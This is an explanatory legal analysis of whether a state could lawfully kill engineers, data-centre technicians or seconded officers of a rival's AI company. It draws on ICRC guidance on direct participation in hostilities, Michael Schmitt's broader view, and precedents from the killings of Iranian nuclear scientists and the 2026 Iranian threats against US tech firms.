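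Iran's Foreign Ministry counted the scientists among the civilians whom Israel had deliberately attacked. The G7 and BRICS statements dealt with the war as a whole and did not single out the scientists, though the BRICS leaders did object specifically to strikes on nuclear sites. IFSH's *Legal aspects of attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities* explains that governments widely regard such strikes as unacceptable because they could release dangerous material. The eleven killings in the war therefore got less attention than the buildings, even though a single killing in peacetime had drawn condemnation as a crime. A burning data center doesn't threaten its neighbors with radiation, so if A's missiles killed engineers, their deaths might well shock people most.

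### In peacetime

Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies. Under the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". In practice, state agents may kill deliberately only if nothing else will stop an imminent threat to somebody's life.

The European Court of Human Rights applied a strict version of this test in 1995. British soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, believing they were about to set off a car bomb. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but ruled against Britain by ten votes to nine because the authorities could have planned the operation with less risk of killing the suspects. An engineer training a model is much further from killing anyone than those three seemed to be.

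A might argue that its human rights duties stop at its own border, as the United States does about its duties under the Covenant. The European Court rejected a similar argument in 2021, when it held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London. Even if A were right, sending assassins into B would violate B's sovereignty.

Governments disagreed about which law covered Fakhrizadeh's killing. The EU and Qatar spoke of human rights, but Dominic Raab, the British foreign secretary, cited humanitarian law and its ban on targeting civilians. Heiko Maas, the German foreign minister, said such an attack was not legitimate, but added that international law may sometimes allow a state to stop a person from carrying out an imminent attack.

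### Taking a direct part in hostilities

In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers at almost any time, but civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. No treaty defines this phrase. The usual starting point is the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, guidance that the Red Cross published in 2009. An act must meet three conditions:

1. It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
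2. It causes that harm directly, in a single step, or it is an integral part of a specific operation that does.
3. Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

The second condition protects most people who work for a war effort. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who drives an ammunition truck. If he is delivering shells to guns at the front, he is taking part directly in hostilities, and the enemy may target him. If he is driving from a factory to a port, he isn't taking part directly, although the enemy may still attack the truck.

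The ICRC treats scientific research and weapons design as indirect participation in hostilities, unless they are an integral part of a specific operation. In a footnote, it reports that a few of the experts it consulted questioned whether this could hold for a person whose knowledge might decide a war, such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

Michael Schmitt, who took part in those meetings, develops the doubt in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He accepts the three conditions but rejects the single-step test, asking instead how critical a person's work is to the use of force against the enemy. He also cites a rule of thumb from Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, that the enemy may be entitled to attack a scientist whose government exempts him from military service because he is more valuable in the laboratory.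 Schmitt says he has too few facts to judge the killings of June 2025 but leans toward thinking them lawful.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) calls the American position a minority view and concludes that deliberately killing civilian scientists is a war crime. It treats Fakhrizadeh as a possible exception because he had done research within the armed forces or a similar formation.

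### Why general research is further away

A warhead has no civilian use, and once an army has a working one, it only takes an order to fire for the designer's work to cause harm. Even so, the ICRC counts the designer as an indirect participant in hostilities. Most copies of a general AI model will never be near a battlefield, and before one can contribute to an attack, someone other than its developer has to adapt it for military use, an army has to adopt it, and an officer has to decide to attack with its help.

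General research also fails the third condition, and Schmitt agrees with the ICRC on this point. He writes that the scientist must be doing the research in order to produce or use a weapon, so research that merely turns out to be useful to a weapons program isn't enough. Zarka made much the same distinction when he said Israel had not killed the scientists for knowing physics.

A might compare C's leading engineers with the nuclear experts in the ICRC's footnote, because superintelligence could be even more decisive than the atomic bomb. But the footnote concerns a war already in progress, while C's company is training its model for customers in peacetime. If A could kill people because their knowledge might one day win a war, it would be hard to say who was safe. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons expert, raised this problem in the Associated Press report carried by Arab News, asking whether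 the next targets would be "students who study physics".

### Aiming at a person or at a building

A can lawfully aim a missile at an engineer only if she has lost her protection from attack, whether she is at her desk or at home. A building has to be a military objective before A can lawfully attack it. The people inside don't have to be lawful targets themselves, but A must count them as civilians when it weighs the expected deaths against the military advantage.

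Suppose one building on B's campus is a military objective because C's armed forces use its servers, and twenty civilian technicians work there during the day and four at night. A doesn't have to show that any of them took part in hostilities, but it must consider striking at night, and it may not strike at all if the expected deaths are excessive. If A strikes during the day in order to kill the technicians, it is attacking civilians. If the building isn't a military objective, striking it is unlawful even if it is empty.

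Israel struck several of the Iranian scientists at home in June 2025. A scientist's apartment is not normally a military objective, so these strikes could be lawful only if the scientist was a lawful target, and even then Israel had to weigh the harm to neighbors. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five such strikes, according to a reprint in Jewish World Review. One strike on a housing complex killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another missed the scientist Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, who was out, and killed his 17-year-old son. The Jerusalem Post reports that a later strike killed Saber and 15 civilians after he had come home to mourn.

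### Four people on C's side

The table assumes that A and C are already at war.

| Person | On the ICRC's view | On Schmitt's broader view |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer training a general model | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer adapting the model for C's army under contract | Protected, except while helping with a particular attack | Perhaps a lawful target, if the work is critical to the fighting |
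| Data center technician | Protected, even when repairing military servers | Probably protected |
| Uniformed officer seconded to the company | Lawful target at any time | Lawful target at any time |

The contract engineer is the hardest case. Writing software that will help C's army find targets is weapons design, which the ICRC considers indirect participation in hostilities. If the same engineer joins the operations room and uses the software to analyze intelligence for a raid that night, the engineer is participating directly. A contractor who did this every night under military command might count as a member of the armed forces and lose protection around the clock.

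The technician keeps the machines running for all users. The ICRC classes supplying an army with electricity or fuel as indirect participation in hostilities, and replacing a failed disk seems no more direct. Technicians are at risk mainly because they work in a building that A may be entitled to bomb.

A may target the officer whatever his job, even if it is reviewing invoices, but must still weigh the expected harm to the civilians sitting next to him. Such cases may become more common. In June 2025 the US Army appointed four technology executives, including one each from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Reservists are generally civilians until they are called up, so their status could change from week to week, and an enemy might not know whether they were on duty at the time of a strike.

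In the test case, A and C are at peace when A decides to act. Assassinating any of the four, including the officer, would be unlawful because none of them is about to kill anyone.

### Iran's warnings to technology workers

Iran's March list of 29 technology sites had already included offices. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reports that the Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies again on 31 March 2026. They told employees of 18 companies to "immediately distance themselves from their workplaces" and people living within a kilometer to leave. The 18 included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also Boeing, Tesla and the bank JP Morgan. The Guards set a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. They said American technology and AI companies were the main element in choosing and tracking the Iranians whom the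 United States and Israel were assassinating.

A White House official replied by pointing to a 90 percent drop in Iranian missile and drone attacks, according to NDTV. The companies' response is known mostly secondhand. The security firm HiveWatch told Semafor that it was getting a surge of calls from owners of data centers and power plants, and that technology companies were tightening security as far away as the United States. Its chief executive admitted that physical security can't do much to stop a rocket. Torre News' *U.S. tech companies ramp up government lobbying amid Iran war uncertainty* (2026) reports that American technology companies also lobbied Washington harder. The White House said it was working with them to limit disruption.

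Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* suggested that Iran might have been bluffing. But NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* cites a Financial Times report that a drone hit an Amazon data center in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media's claim of an attack on an Oracle site in Dubai the next day.

Humanitarian law requires an attacker to give civilians effective warning when circumstances permit, so the Guards could present their message as a precaution. But a warning doesn't make an office a military objective, and an employee who ignores the warning remains a civilian. The law also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorize civilians.

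The killings may have been meant largely to frighten other scientists, as Israel's were in 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security says that Israel used social media to warn a larger group of Iranian scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. Such threats might work better on AI engineers, who can usually find another job in a safer country. Killing a few AI engineers would probably achieve less than killing scientists did in Iran, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model and many of them have changed employers. The institute argues that only a handful of people understood how the parts of Iran's secret program fitted together.

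### Would foreign victims change the reaction?

The dead on B's campus could come from a dozen countries and might include A's own citizens. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that more than a third of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

A case from Gaza suggests that the victims' nationality matters a great deal. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, including three Britons, an Australian, a Pole and an American-Canadian. Within days Joe Biden warned Benjamin Netanyahu that American policy might change, and Israel dismissed two officers and agreed to let in more aid. By then the war had killed nearly 200 other aid workers, most of them Palestinian, without a comparable response. The comparison is imperfect, because aid workers attract more sympathy than software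 engineers and Israel called the strike a mistake, which A could hardly do.

The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists are the main evidence for expecting a weaker international reaction. Almost every major power except the United States objected in some form to Fakhrizadeh's killing, but Israel faced no visible consequences. Uncertainty about who was responsible can't fully explain this, because Israel claimed the killings of June 2025, and three days later the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

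But the victims' work made it easier for governments to drop the matter. In 2007 the Security Council had put both Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, one of the eleven killed in 2025, on its sanctions list for nuclear or missile activities. Engineers at C's company are not on any such list. They work for a private employer on a product that the customers' states have bought, and their families can speak freely to reporters in countries whose governments need votes. More countries should therefore protest, and for longer. The protest would do A more harm than Fakhrizadeh's death did Israel only if some of those countries provided aid, trade or weapons that A needed, as the United States did for Israel in April 2024.
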